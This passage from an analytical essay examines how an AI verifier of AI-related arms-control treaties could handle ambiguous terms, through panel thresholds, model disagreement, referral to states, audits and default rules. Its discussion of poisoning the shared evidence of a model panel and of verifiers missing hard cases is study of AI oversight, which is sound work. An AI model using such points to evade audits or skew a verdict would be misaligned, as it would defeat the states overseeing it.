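In the training-data example, a developer used 0.8*T* of computation to update a model's parameters and 0.4*T* to have another model write its training text. The limit was *T*. Suppose 26 members of a 100-member panel count only the updating, for a total of 0.8*T*. Another 12 also count the computation behind the half of the text that the new model learned from, for a total of *T*, which is within the limit. The other 62 count everything and find a violation at 1.2*T*. This split is invented, but a majority for the broadest reading is plausible because models tend to read rules broadly.

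The verifier cannot declare a violation, since 62 per cent is far below 95. A lower threshold could change that, and it would also imply a different view of which mistake is worse. Treat the panel's share, *p*, as the chance that the accusing side's reading is right. Let a wrongful finding cost *F* and a missed violation cost *M*. Declaring a violation then does less harm on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or

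*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

| Share required | Verdict with 62 of 100 | Cost of a wrongful finding, compared with a missed violation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | Violation | Equal |
| 60 per cent | Violation | 1.5 times |
| 80 per cent | No violation | 4 times |
| 95 per cent | No violation | 19 times |

Parties that choose 95 per cent therefore act as if one wrongful finding were as bad as 19 missed violations. That might suit a treaty whose violations do limited damage. Yudkowsky and Soares think that one successful attempt to build superintelligence would kill everyone, so they could hardly accept that ratio for the limit on training runs.

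The threshold also affects how much the choice of panel matters. If the rule required 60 per cent, replacing three of the 62 members who sided with the accuser with readers who favoured the developer would reverse the verdict. Under the 95 per cent rule, the accuser would have to replace 33 of the other 38 members to reverse it.

A treaty body could not replace the threshold with Dong and colleagues' disagreement score, because the score is 0.19 whether 95 per cent of interpreters find a violation or 5 per cent do.

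### One state's freedom, another's protection

When Germany claimed the freedom to close the Kiel Canal, Poland stood to lose the munitions it was waiting for. In an arms control treaty, each party gives up some weapons because the others do, so reading one party's promise narrowly likewise reduces what the others get in return. The judges in the San Juan case similarly held that Nicaragua's sovereignty and Costa Rica's right balanced each other.

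Supporters of strict construction can reply that the rule is the same for everyone, so a state that loses some protection when its rival is accused gains some freedom when it is accused itself. This argument is fairly good for two countries with similar weapons programmes but poor for a country with no AI developers. No one would accuse such a country of exceeding the limit on training runs, but it would still bear the risk if others did. It would therefore have reason to insist on a lower threshold before signing.

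### Designing around the text

Under the 95 per cent rule, a developer can exploit any reading that more than 5 per cent of the panel accepts. Suppose the developer in the example uses 10*T* of computation to write training text instead of 0.4*T*. The 12 members who count half of it now get a total of 5.8*T* and change sides, so 74 find a violation. The other 26 count only the updating and will clear the developer however much computation it uses on the text. After a few such decisions, every company would know that it could use any amount of computation this way without being found in violation. Strict construction would still have produced a permissive rule that no state had agreed to.

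The parties can respond by improving the text, but adding detail can make it easier to design around. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) distinguishes vague terms, which have unclear boundaries, from general terms, which cover a wide category. In 1885, a ban on horse-drawn carriages in a park would have been precise, but unlike a ban on vehicles, it would not have covered the first cars a year later.

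Canfil tested this in a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. The 450 participants, law students and lawyers with at least a year of graduate legal training, wrote opinions on whether a new satellite counted towards an invented space treaty's limit of 1,000 per country. One version of the treaty defined the restricted satellites in specific terms, such as an orbit around a "planetary barycenter", and the other used general terms, such as a "gravitational centerpoint". Participants readily applied the specific version to a satellite with familiar technology, but mostly thought it did not cover one with an unfamiliar orbit that depended on the Earth, Sun and Moon together. Canfil puts this effect at −4.8 on a seven-point scale. Under the general version, participants tended to restrict both satellites.

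Some participants advised a neutral registry, and others advised a government that badly wanted to launch. The choice of client made little difference to their conclusions, although the government's advisers wrote more about credibility and less about plain meaning. The general version also included some vague provisions, which should have made agreement harder.

The experiment supports general drafting, but an average opinion that leans towards restriction does not establish 95 per cent agreement. The participants were also giving their best advice rather than applying a rule that favoured the accused. Canfil's two historical cases show more about what strict construction might do.

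The Geneva Protocol of 1925 has fewer than 350 words. It condemns the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and all analogous materials. In 1965 news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces had used powerful new kinds of tear gas in combat. The United States had not ratified the Protocol. President Nixon wanted to join it, but an official review in 1969 concluded that most opinion probably favoured a reading that covered tear gas. Only Australia and Portugal openly supported the American reading, which excluded it. In 1975 President Ford renounced the use of tear gas in war, and the United States ratified the Protocol.

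Canfil contrasts this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is about 400 times longer. He writes that because the convention's exhaustive list of banned chemicals omitted the Novichok nerve agents, its members could not find Russia in breach after the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury. They spent more than two years negotiating additions to the list and putting them into effect.

His account of the Convention is mistaken, because the ban rests on its general definition rather than its lists, and poisoning a former spy is not a permitted purpose. In March 2018 Britain, France, Germany and the United States jointly stated that such use by a party would be a clear violation. Russia denied involvement, so the dispute was mainly about who had done it. (Canfil also writes that Sergei Skripal and his daughter died. Both survived, although a woman who later came across the discarded poison did not.)

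The tear gas case is also more complicated than he suggests. Ford renounced only the first use of tear gas, as a matter of national policy, with exceptions such as rescuing downed aircrews. His administration continued to maintain that the Protocol did not cover tear gas. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly had voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, that it did. If those governments had been the panel, 96 per cent of those voting would have found a violation, enough to meet a 95 per cent threshold. If abstentions had counted as finding no violation, the share would have fallen to 67 per cent. A 95 per cent rule would therefore have to specify how to count interpreters who cannot decide.

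With these corrections, the cases still support Canfil's distinction between general and vague terms. The Convention's general definition covered an agent that was not on its lists, and a panel would almost certainly reach 95 per cent on using it to poison someone. But declarations depend mainly on the lists. Before the additions took effect in 2020, a state that failed to declare a small stock of Novichok for permitted research would not clearly have broken the declaration rules for listed chemicals. If the parties had ordered a verifier to read strictly, they could not have fixed that by also telling it to read the lists broadly.

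General terms would not solve every problem with strict construction. The Convention's condition that "types and quantities" fit a permitted purpose is vague in borderline cases, so a state could stockpile chemicals as long as no more than 94 per cent of the panel objected.

### Who finds that a text is clear

Strict construction assumes that a reader can tell a clear text from an unclear one before choosing a reading. In 1932 the Permanent Court considered whether a convention that banned night work in industry for "women" covered women in management. The majority thought the word was clear and that the ban did cover them. In his dissent, the Italian judge Dionisio Anzilotti replied that nobody can call an article clear before working out the convention's subject and aim. If he was right, a reader applying strict construction is already interpreting the treaty when deciding whether its text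 is unclear.

The 95 per cent rule partly avoids this problem because nobody has to certify that the text is clear. The verifier counts how many readers reach the same verdict. Clifford and colleagues similarly use disagreement between ways of applying the same principles to measure how much of the result comes from whoever applies the principles rather than from the principles themselves. The disagreement does not show that any of those ways is wrong.

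The outcome could still depend on which models are chosen for the panel. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports how six language models applied written rubrics to Korean support dialogues. In 36 cases, the client had only hinted at a situation covered by an exception, so the literal and intended readings could lead to different verdicts. Depending on the model, between 43 and 92 per cent of the verdicts in these cases followed the literal reading. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, followed it about 90 per cent of the time, while two of Google's Gemini models did so close to 50 per cent of the time. If a literal reading counted against an accused state, a panel made up of copies of GPT-5.4 nano would come close to the threshold, while a panel of those Gemini models would fall far short of it.

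The language of the rubric also mattered. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed the literal reading in 78 per cent of verdicts with Korean rubrics and 65 per cent with English ones. Treaties often have several equally authoritative language versions, so a panel that read only the English text might find more or less doubt than one that read them all. Choosing the panel's models, languages and questions is an interpretive choice, which the parties could make themselves by agreeing on them before any dispute arose.

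### Agreement for the wrong reasons

A panel of similar models could reach the 95 per cent threshold because its members share a mistake. The earlier calculation for 20 members assumed that they voted independently. If each has an 80 per cent chance of finding a violation in a disputed case and their votes are independent, at least 19 of them will find one only about 7 per cent of the time. But if they are so alike that they always vote together, the panel will find a violation 80 per cent of the time. The threshold would then protect the state no better than asking one model.

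Using different models does not make their votes independent if they all rely on the same evidence. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026), a mathematical treatment of panels of evaluators, separates each evaluator's private randomness from the environment they all share. When that environment varies, their votes may not be independent. A false report planted in a database that every panel member searches could bias all their votes in the same direction.

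There is some evidence that models from different companies read the same text differently. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* measures agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. When each model judged the same case three times, its agreement with itself ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. When models gave no reasons, agreement between models from different companies averaged 0.55 with Korean rubrics and 0.71 with English ones. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences between the models. In Clifford and colleagues' experiment, most of the disagreement seemed to come from each model's own instability, so how much each source contributes probably depends on the models and the task. Where models from different companies usually disagree, a verdict they share is better evidence that the text is clear.

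Asking the models to write their reasons before the verdict raised agreement between models from different companies to 0.64 and 0.78. The models may have read the rules more carefully, or they may have settled on the same persuasive argument. Either explanation fits the figures, so a treaty body should not take the higher agreement as proof that the text is clearer.

The parties could add human lawyers from different legal traditions to the panel and give some members separate evidence files. Before relying on the panel, they could test it on old disputes that divided competent lawyers, such as whether the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas. If the models all agreed on every dispute, the panel would be too uniform to show when a treaty was unclear.

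## Referring hard cases back to states

Strict construction gives a verifier a rule for deciding unclear cases, but the verifier still decides them. States could instead take those cases back through referral, in which the verifier hands an interpretive question to the treaty's parties or to a body they control. The treaty has to specify who can start a referral, who answers it, how many votes an answer needs, and what default rule governs the disputed conduct until an answer comes. Many referrals have never received an answer, so the default rule has often determined the outcome.

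### When French judges had to ask the legislature

Before the Revolution, France's high courts issued general rulings that worked much like legislation and often obstructed the king's reforms. The revolutionaries wanted judges who only applied the law. A statute of August 1790 forbade courts to make general rules and told them to turn to the legislature whenever they thought it necessary to interpret a law. Under another statute that year, a new high court could quash a judgment for misapplying the law, but it had to send the case to another court for a fresh decision. If it quashed two judgments in a case and a third court still decided the same way, the question had to go to the legislature, which settled what the law meant.

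Compulsory referral applied only after courts had disagreed repeatedly, which anyone could check, whereas voluntary referral depended on a judge's own sense of doubt. A judge could avoid responsibility for a difficult or politically dangerous case by sending it to the legislature in Paris. Litigants then had to wait for a legislature that was fighting a war and rewriting much of French law, and it often replied that the existing law was already clear. When legislators did explain the law, they could see which side would win, so they were also deciding the lawsuit.

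The Civil Code of 1804 ended voluntary referral. Under Article 4, a judge who refuses to decide because the law is silent, obscure or inadequate can face prosecution for denying justice. Article 5 kept the 1790 ban on judges laying down general rules when they decide cases, and that ban is still in force. Compulsory referral survived in altered forms until 1837, when a statute made the high court's second ruling in a case binding on the next court to hear it.

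France stopped having courts refer unclear laws to the legislature, even though the legislature could answer by majority vote. Treaty parties often need unanimity, so answers are harder to get. But the French legislature had to answer hundreds of courts about all of French law, while a treaty's parties would answer questions about one text, perhaps from only one verifier.

### Settling cases before the verifier starts work

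The parties can answer some questions before any state is accused. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that a treaty's tribunal could explore hypothetical cases in advance, which it calls "jurisprudential red teaming". AI agents would consult the rulings and might eventually extrapolate from them. The parties to a treaty with an AI verifier could do this themselves by agreeing on answers to a few hundred invented cases. They could show the verifier some of the cases and answers as guidance and keep the rest secret as a test. If the verifier answered the secret cases incorrectly, they would not deploy it.

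A method from Dong and colleagues could help find useful cases. They gave a language model pairs of rival policies and asked it for situations that, if possible, complied with one policy and violated the other. Negotiators could do this with two readings of the same article. Given two readings of "training run" in the draft treaty against superintelligence, a model might well suggest the case of the developer who trains on synthetic data.

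In one dataset, Dong and colleagues' ranking of policies by ambiguity became stable well before they had used all 60 cases and 30 simulated interpreters. They acknowledge that this does not show that the cases cover everything that could happen, because a model that keeps inventing cases tends to repeat itself. For example, the negotiators of the INF Treaty would have had to imagine an armed drone that returns and lands.

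Test cases on which the parties cannot agree may be the most useful, because they reveal disagreements before the treaty is signed. The parties can then rewrite the term or mark it for referral. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions "schedules for delegated interpretation", and such a schedule could let the verifier apply the numerical limit on training runs but require it to send the parties every dispute about what counts as part of a run. Negotiators sometimes choose unclear words because they could not agree on clear ones, and a few hundred test cases would reopen that argument and could cause the talks to collapse.

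### Asking the parties during a case

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to deal with questions under their first agreements on strategic arms, including the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. Its tasks included compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". Either government could raise a matter, the two delegations discussed it in private, and nothing was settled unless both agreed.

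This worked for some technical disputes. The treaty forbade testing air-defence radars "in an ABM mode" but did not define the phrase. In the 1970s the United States complained that a Soviet air-defence radar had apparently tracked missiles during tests. The activity stopped, and in 1978 the two governments agreed on what the phrase meant. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that hid work on American missile silos, and the United States made the shelters smaller.

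The Commission could not settle the dispute over a large radar that American satellites found near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in 1983. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. This radar was far inland, but Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Moscow did not admit the violation until 1989.

In 1993 the United States brought the Commission the vaguer question of when a defence against shorter-range missiles becomes a defence against long-range ones. The parties answered in 1997 with agreements that allowed interceptors with speeds of up to 3 kilometres per second, provided that nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. For faster interceptors, the parties agreed on the same limits for targets but left each government to judge whether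 its own system complied. The agreements never took effect, and each government followed its own reading until the United States left the treaty in 2002.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers created a Joint Commission with more detailed procedures. *Annex IV*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), let any participant call a meeting, which had to take place within a week, or within three days if urgent. Decisions normally needed consensus, so Iran could block them, but disputes about inspectors' access to suspicious sites could be settled by five of the eight votes. The five Western participants, counting the European Union, could therefore outvote Iran, Russia and China. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the remaining four no longer had enough votes to do so.

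The Joint Commission did resolve some unclear terms. According to Blanc and Acton (2017), Iran complied with its findings on ambiguous provisions. In one finding, the participants decided that uranium left in certain kinds of waste did not count towards the deal's 300-kilogram limit on Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium if Iran could not recover it. The states concerned settled this question themselves, and it resembles the question of which operations count towards a training run. But the Joint Commission's work was confidential, and the decision became public only in December 2016, after critics had complained about secret exemptions.

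Section T of the deal was a harder case. It banned activities that could help Iran design a nuclear explosive device, including work with certain detonation systems unless the Joint Commission approved a non-nuclear use. The section did not mention the International Atomic Energy Agency or explain how anyone would verify it. In September 2017 the Agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, asked the Joint Commission to clarify which technology the section covered and what role his inspectors had (Murphy, 2017, *IAEA Chief Calls for Clarity on Disputed Section of Iran Nuclear Deal*, Reuters). In an interview carried by Business Recorder, Amano said "our tools are limited". Russia held that the Agency had no authority over Section T, but the Western powers and the Agency disagreed.

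Jarrett Blanc, a former American official who had worked on the deal, thought the request unwise. In *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (2017), he wrote that the Agency reportedly believed it could do 90 to 95 per cent of the work with its existing powers. None of the situations outside those powers had yet arisen. He also warned that a list of exact specifications might "essentially license Iran" to work just below them. He preferred to take specific, well-sourced concerns to Russia, which he thought would be easier to win over on those than on the theory of Section T.

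This goes against the idea of settling cases in advance. Governments may argue less about an invented case because nobody is accused, but they also have less reason to give way. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the United Nations, disagreed with Blanc. She said the deal would have no meaning unless the parties had "a common understanding of its terms", according to Iran Watch's *Ambassador Haley on IAEA Inspections* (2017). The Joint Commission is not publicly known to have answered Amano. The Agency's board had authorised it to consult the Joint Commission (IAEA, August 2017), but that did not oblige the participants to reply.

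### Interpretations that bind the interpreter

Some treaties let the parties adopt an authoritative interpretation, which binds whoever applies the text. Article IX:2 of the agreement that created the World Trade Organization gives its members "exclusive authority" to do this by a three-quarters majority. They have never formally used it. In 1999, during a dispute over bananas, the European Communities asked for an interpretation of the rules on when a winning government may retaliate, but the members did not adopt one. Panels and the Appellate Body meanwhile did much of the interpreting that the agreement had reserved for the members.

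The members have had more success informally. A WTO agreement requires a "reasonable interval" between publishing a technical regulation and enforcing it, and in 2001 trade ministers agreed that this normally meant at least six months. Indonesia later challenged an American ban on clove cigarettes that had taken effect after three months. In 2012 the Appellate Body held that the ministers' decision was a later agreement between the parties about meaning, which the Vienna rules require an interpreter to take into account, and the United States lost on that point. The Appellate Body also held that the decision was not an Article IX:2 interpretation, because the responsible council had not recommended it.

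The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) let a commission of the three countries' trade ministers issue interpretations that bound its investment tribunals. Article 1105 promised foreign investors treatment in accordance with international law, including "fair and equitable treatment". In April 2001, the tribunal in *Pope & Talbot v. Canada* held that fairness was a duty beyond the minimum that international law required. On 31 July, the ministers issued a note stating that Article 1105 required only the minimum standard in customary international law.

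Investors objected that the ministers had amended the treaty without following the amendment procedure, and while their governments were defending claims. The *Pope & Talbot* tribunal largely agreed, writing in 2002 that it would call the note an amendment if it had to choose. It did not have to, because it found that Canada had breached the narrower standard as well. Later tribunals accepted the note. In *ADF v. United States* (2003), the arbitrators reasoned that nothing in NAFTA let a tribunal decide whether the parties' interpretation was really an amendment.

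An AI verifier should probably take the same view. If it could reject the parties' answer on the ground that it amends the treaty, the verifier would still have the final say on the question. The complaint about pending cases is stronger, and parties could address it by applying new interpretations only to later conduct. But then the case that prompted the referral would still need a decision without the new interpretation.

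The note also shows that an answer from states can itself need interpreting. The tribunal in *Mondev v. United States* (2002) accepted that customary law set the standard but held that this law had developed since the 1920s, when a well-known case required outrageous conduct for a breach. Arbitrators therefore kept deciding what the minimum standard required.

NAFTA's three governments could agree quickly because they had a shared interest as targets of investors' claims, and the investors had no vote. In an arms control dispute, the accuser and the accused usually both have a vote, and almost any answer that one dislikes benefits the other.

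### Rulings that expire

The draft treaty against superintelligence lets its director-general immediately change the limit on training runs, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if inaction would pose a security risk. The change needs no prior agreement, but it lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. If the Council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, it votes.

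Even this voting rule is unclear. The article requires a majority of members "present and voting", while the drafters' notes refer to a simple majority of the Council's members. The Council has 15 members and can meet with ten present, so six votes might be enough under the article, but the notes seem to require eight.

The procedure covers technical limits, not decisions on particular cases. If it were applied to an AI verifier, a ruling in a hard case would stand for thirty days and then expire unless the states confirmed it, so no ruling could become permanent just because they failed to act.

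Actions taken during the thirty days may have permanent effects, though. According to the notes in If Anyone Builds It, 16 H100 chips need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, 1,600 chips would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ in about a week. If the verifier provisionally ruled that writing synthetic data did not count, a developer could finish four full-sized runs before the ruling expired. A provisional finding of violation is risky too, since another government might cite it to justify an attack. A treaty could prevent that by barring governments from using unconfirmed findings as grounds for force.

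| Procedure | Who starts it | Who answers | Votes needed | What applies meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases before deployment | The parties | The parties | Usually all of them | The verifier is not yet in use |
| Standing Consultative Commission | Either government | Both governments | Both | Each follows its own reading |
| Joint Commission | Any participant | The participants | Consensus, or five on access | Usually no fixed rule |
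| WTO Article IX:2 | A member, through the responsible council | All members | Three-quarters | Adjudicators keep deciding cases |
| NAFTA note | Any of the three governments | Their trade ministers | All three | Tribunals keep deciding cases |
| Thirty-day changes in the draft treaty | The director-general | The Executive Council | A majority | The change applies, then lapses |

### Can a model tell that a case is hard?

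A verifier that chooses which cases to refer can keep a case by finding it clear. The European Union has had this problem with human judges. A national court of last resort must normally refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice, unless the answer is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt. In the *CILFIT* case of 1982, the Court added that the national judges must be convinced that courts in other member states would find the answer equally obvious, but the national judges still decide whether they meet that test.

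Language models risk giving a confident answer to a question that has none. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used 20 datasets to test whether 20 models declined to answer such questions. They concluded that larger models did little better. Extra training in reasoning, which helps models with mathematics and science, made them 24 per cent worse at abstaining on average. A carefully written instruction helped but did not remove the problem.

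*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists six kinds of unanswerable question in the benchmark. Some resemble treaty disputes, such as questions that have several possible readings and questions that are inherently subjective. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, so a model cannot score well by always abstaining. But it sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable, while treaty cases vary in how answerable they are. Many of its questions are also unanswerable only because a fact is missing, and in a treaty case a verifier could ask an inspector to find that fact.

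The models tested in 2025 are old by now, and part of the problem may be how they express doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally recognized when a problem was unsolvable but failed to abstain. If the same is true of legal questions, an operator might be able to detect the doubt in the model's internal activity. Training can also help. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models rewarded for efficient reasoning got better at abstaining when a task left out necessary information.

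*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests something closer to referral, in which a cheap AI judge keeps the cases it is confident about and passes the others to a stronger model. On pairs of answers matched for style, the judge's confidence scored 0.84 for separating its right decisions from its wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when the judges had to assess prose without a reference answer, every model tested was close to chance and still confident. A verifier deciding a new question of interpretation would also have no reference answer.

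Comparing several models may not reveal which cases are doubtful. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) studied cases from the European Court of Human Rights and found that AI judges agreed with one another far more than with trained human annotators. The AI judges were too generous when deciding whether a restriction on a right is proportionate, which is the hardest step. A panel of such models might therefore agree even on cases that ought to go to the parties.

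The evidence so far supports letting a verifier refer hard cases to states, but not relying on it to identify all of them. If it wrongly classified a hard case as clear, it would settle on one reading without flagging the ambiguity (ambiguity collapse), and the parties would see an ordinary determination.

### Fifty questions a year

Suppose a verifier makes 100,000 determinations a year, 1 per cent of them are hard, and every 20 hard cases raise the same question. These numbers are invented. They give 1,000 hard cases but only 50 questions:

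100,000 × 0.01 ÷ 20 = 50

A body that met every three months, as the Joint Commission was supposed to, would have 12 or 13 questions at each meeting. Diplomats could perhaps manage that if lawyers prepared the answers. But the number of questions depends heavily on the assumptions. If 3 per cent of cases were hard and each question covered only five of them, there would be 600 questions a year. Somebody also has to decide which cases raise the same question, and a verifier that grouped them badly could treat an unresolved dispute as already settled.

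False alarms may be a bigger burden than hard cases. Suppose the verifier flags 80 per cent of the 1,000 hard cases and, mistakenly, 5 per cent of the 99,000 clear ones. It then refers 800 hard cases and 4,950 clear ones, so only about one referral in seven deserves the parties' attention. French legislators received questions they thought the law already answered, and read referrals less carefully as a result. Governments would probably do the same.

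The verifier would miss the other 200 hard cases. If it tends to miss every case that raises a particular question, those 200 cases would amount to ten questions a year that it answers in place of the parties.

Deadlock adds to the backlog. Suppose 50 new questions arise each year, the parties answer 30, and each unanswered question comes up 20 times a year. After five years, 100 questions are open and the verifier applies the default rule to 2,000 cases a year, twice the total number of hard cases in the first year.

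### Referrals the verifier cannot prevent

The treaty could give each party the right to force a referral. The accused state would use this right whenever it expected a better result from diplomats, and an accuser could use it if the verifier cleared a rival. But parties can only challenge rulings they know about, and under the draft treaty, the agency shares information about a declared training run with the other parties only if it finds a violation. If an AI verifier worked under the same rule, the other parties wouldn't see its lenient readings, although the developers who benefited from them would know. To make these readings open to challenge, the verifier could publish its reasoning with the company's name and technical secrets removed.

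A right to force referrals is also open to abuse. If a disputed activity had to stop while the parties considered it, a government could use repeated referrals to halt work in its rival's laboratories. The draft treaty limits challenge inspections, which states can request at suspicious sites, to 20 a year in any one country. A similar cap could apply to referrals, but it would have to be low. If 50 parties could each force even one referral a year, they could add 50 questions to the 50 in the example.

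Random audits can catch misreadings that the verifier didn't flag as doubtful and no government complained about. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests routinely comparing agents' legal judgements with those of a certified AI agent from a third party. If the auditor were another language model, it might make the same mistakes as the verifier, so people should check at least some of the sample.

If auditors pick a share *s* of all determinations, their chance of seeing at least one of 20 cases that raise the same question is

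1 − (1 − *s*)²⁰

Auditing 1 per cent of determinations means reading 1,000 a year and gives an 18 per cent chance of seeing any particular question. Auditing 10 per cent means reading 10,000 and raises the chance to 88 per cent. Small audits are better at finding questions that come up often, and those are also the questions where the verifier's answer works most like a rule. Auditors could improve their odds by sampling more cases that are close to a legal limit or where the verifier changed its answer when someone reworded the question.

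### Deadlines and default rules

Deadlines seem to work only if something happens when they expire. The Iran deal gave the Joint Commission 15 days to resolve a complaint before the matter could go to foreign ministers, but let the participants extend that period. Britain, France and Germany filed a complaint on 14 January 2020. By 4 February the participants had extended the discussion indefinitely, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*.

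The same deal had a stricter procedure for exports of nuclear-related goods to Iran. A working group had 30 working days to consider each proposal, and it recommended approval if nobody objected. Otherwise it recommended refusal, unless two members sent the proposal to the full Joint Commission and all the participants approved it within ten working days. Every proposal therefore got an answer, even when the governments disagreed.

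When a council is evenly split, the choice of default can determine whether an inspection takes place. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote to stop it within 12 hours, so an even split would let it proceed. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, an on-site inspection needs 30 of 51 votes in favour, so an even split would block it.

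A default can take effect even when the body meant to answer no longer works. PIR Center's *JCPOA at a Deadlock* (2025) quotes an August 2025 letter in which China told the Security Council that the Joint Commission could not work effectively because the United States had left the deal. But under a separate Security Council procedure, old UN sanctions on Iran would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained that month. Only four of the 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the UN reimposed them in September, although Russia and China rejected this as invalid.

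While states decide a referred case, the side favoured by the default rule has a reason to delay. If the disputed conduct may continue, the accused state can raise procedural objections until it has finished. If the conduct must stop, the accuser can raise objections to prolong the halt. Letting the verifier's reading stand until the parties replace it lets states that like the reading keep it, as happened with the WTO Appellate Body's rulings on zeroing.

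A single default for all conduct would therefore be a poor choice. The parties could instead compare the harm from two possible mistakes, as they could when setting the panel's threshold for a violation. Let *H* be the harm from letting prohibited conduct continue while the parties decide, and *D* the harm from stopping lawful conduct for the same period. Stopping is the better default when *q*, the chance that the parties will eventually find the conduct prohibited, is above *D*/(*D* + *H*).

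In the invented panel on synthetic data, 62 of 100 interpreters found a violation, so *q* can be treated as 0.62. For the developer, *H* may be much larger than *D*, because a finished model is easy to copy and hard to recall. If *H* is nine times *D*, the developer should stop whenever *q* is above 10 per cent. For a university with ten chips in each of two buildings, continuing does little lasting damage, because inspectors can still require it to declare the chips later. If *H* is only a quarter of *D*, the university should stop only when *q* is above 80 per cent. At 62 per cent, the developer should therefore pause and the university should continue. A 95 per cent rule for final findings could apply alongside this, since pausing a training run is much less serious than declaring that a state has broken a treaty.

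Stopping an activity during a referral can also do permanent damage. A developer can usually save a training run and resume it, but a laboratory that stops growing bacteria for a vaccine may lose the batch and miss the season when farmers need it. Some activities are also only partly reversible. A state can fill in a test shaft but can't undo a detonation, and it can reverse lowering the device only until it decides to fire. If the treaty just said "irreversible conduct", the verifier would have to interpret that term too. The parties could instead list the activities that must stop during a referral, and review the list whenever a case arose that it didn't cover.
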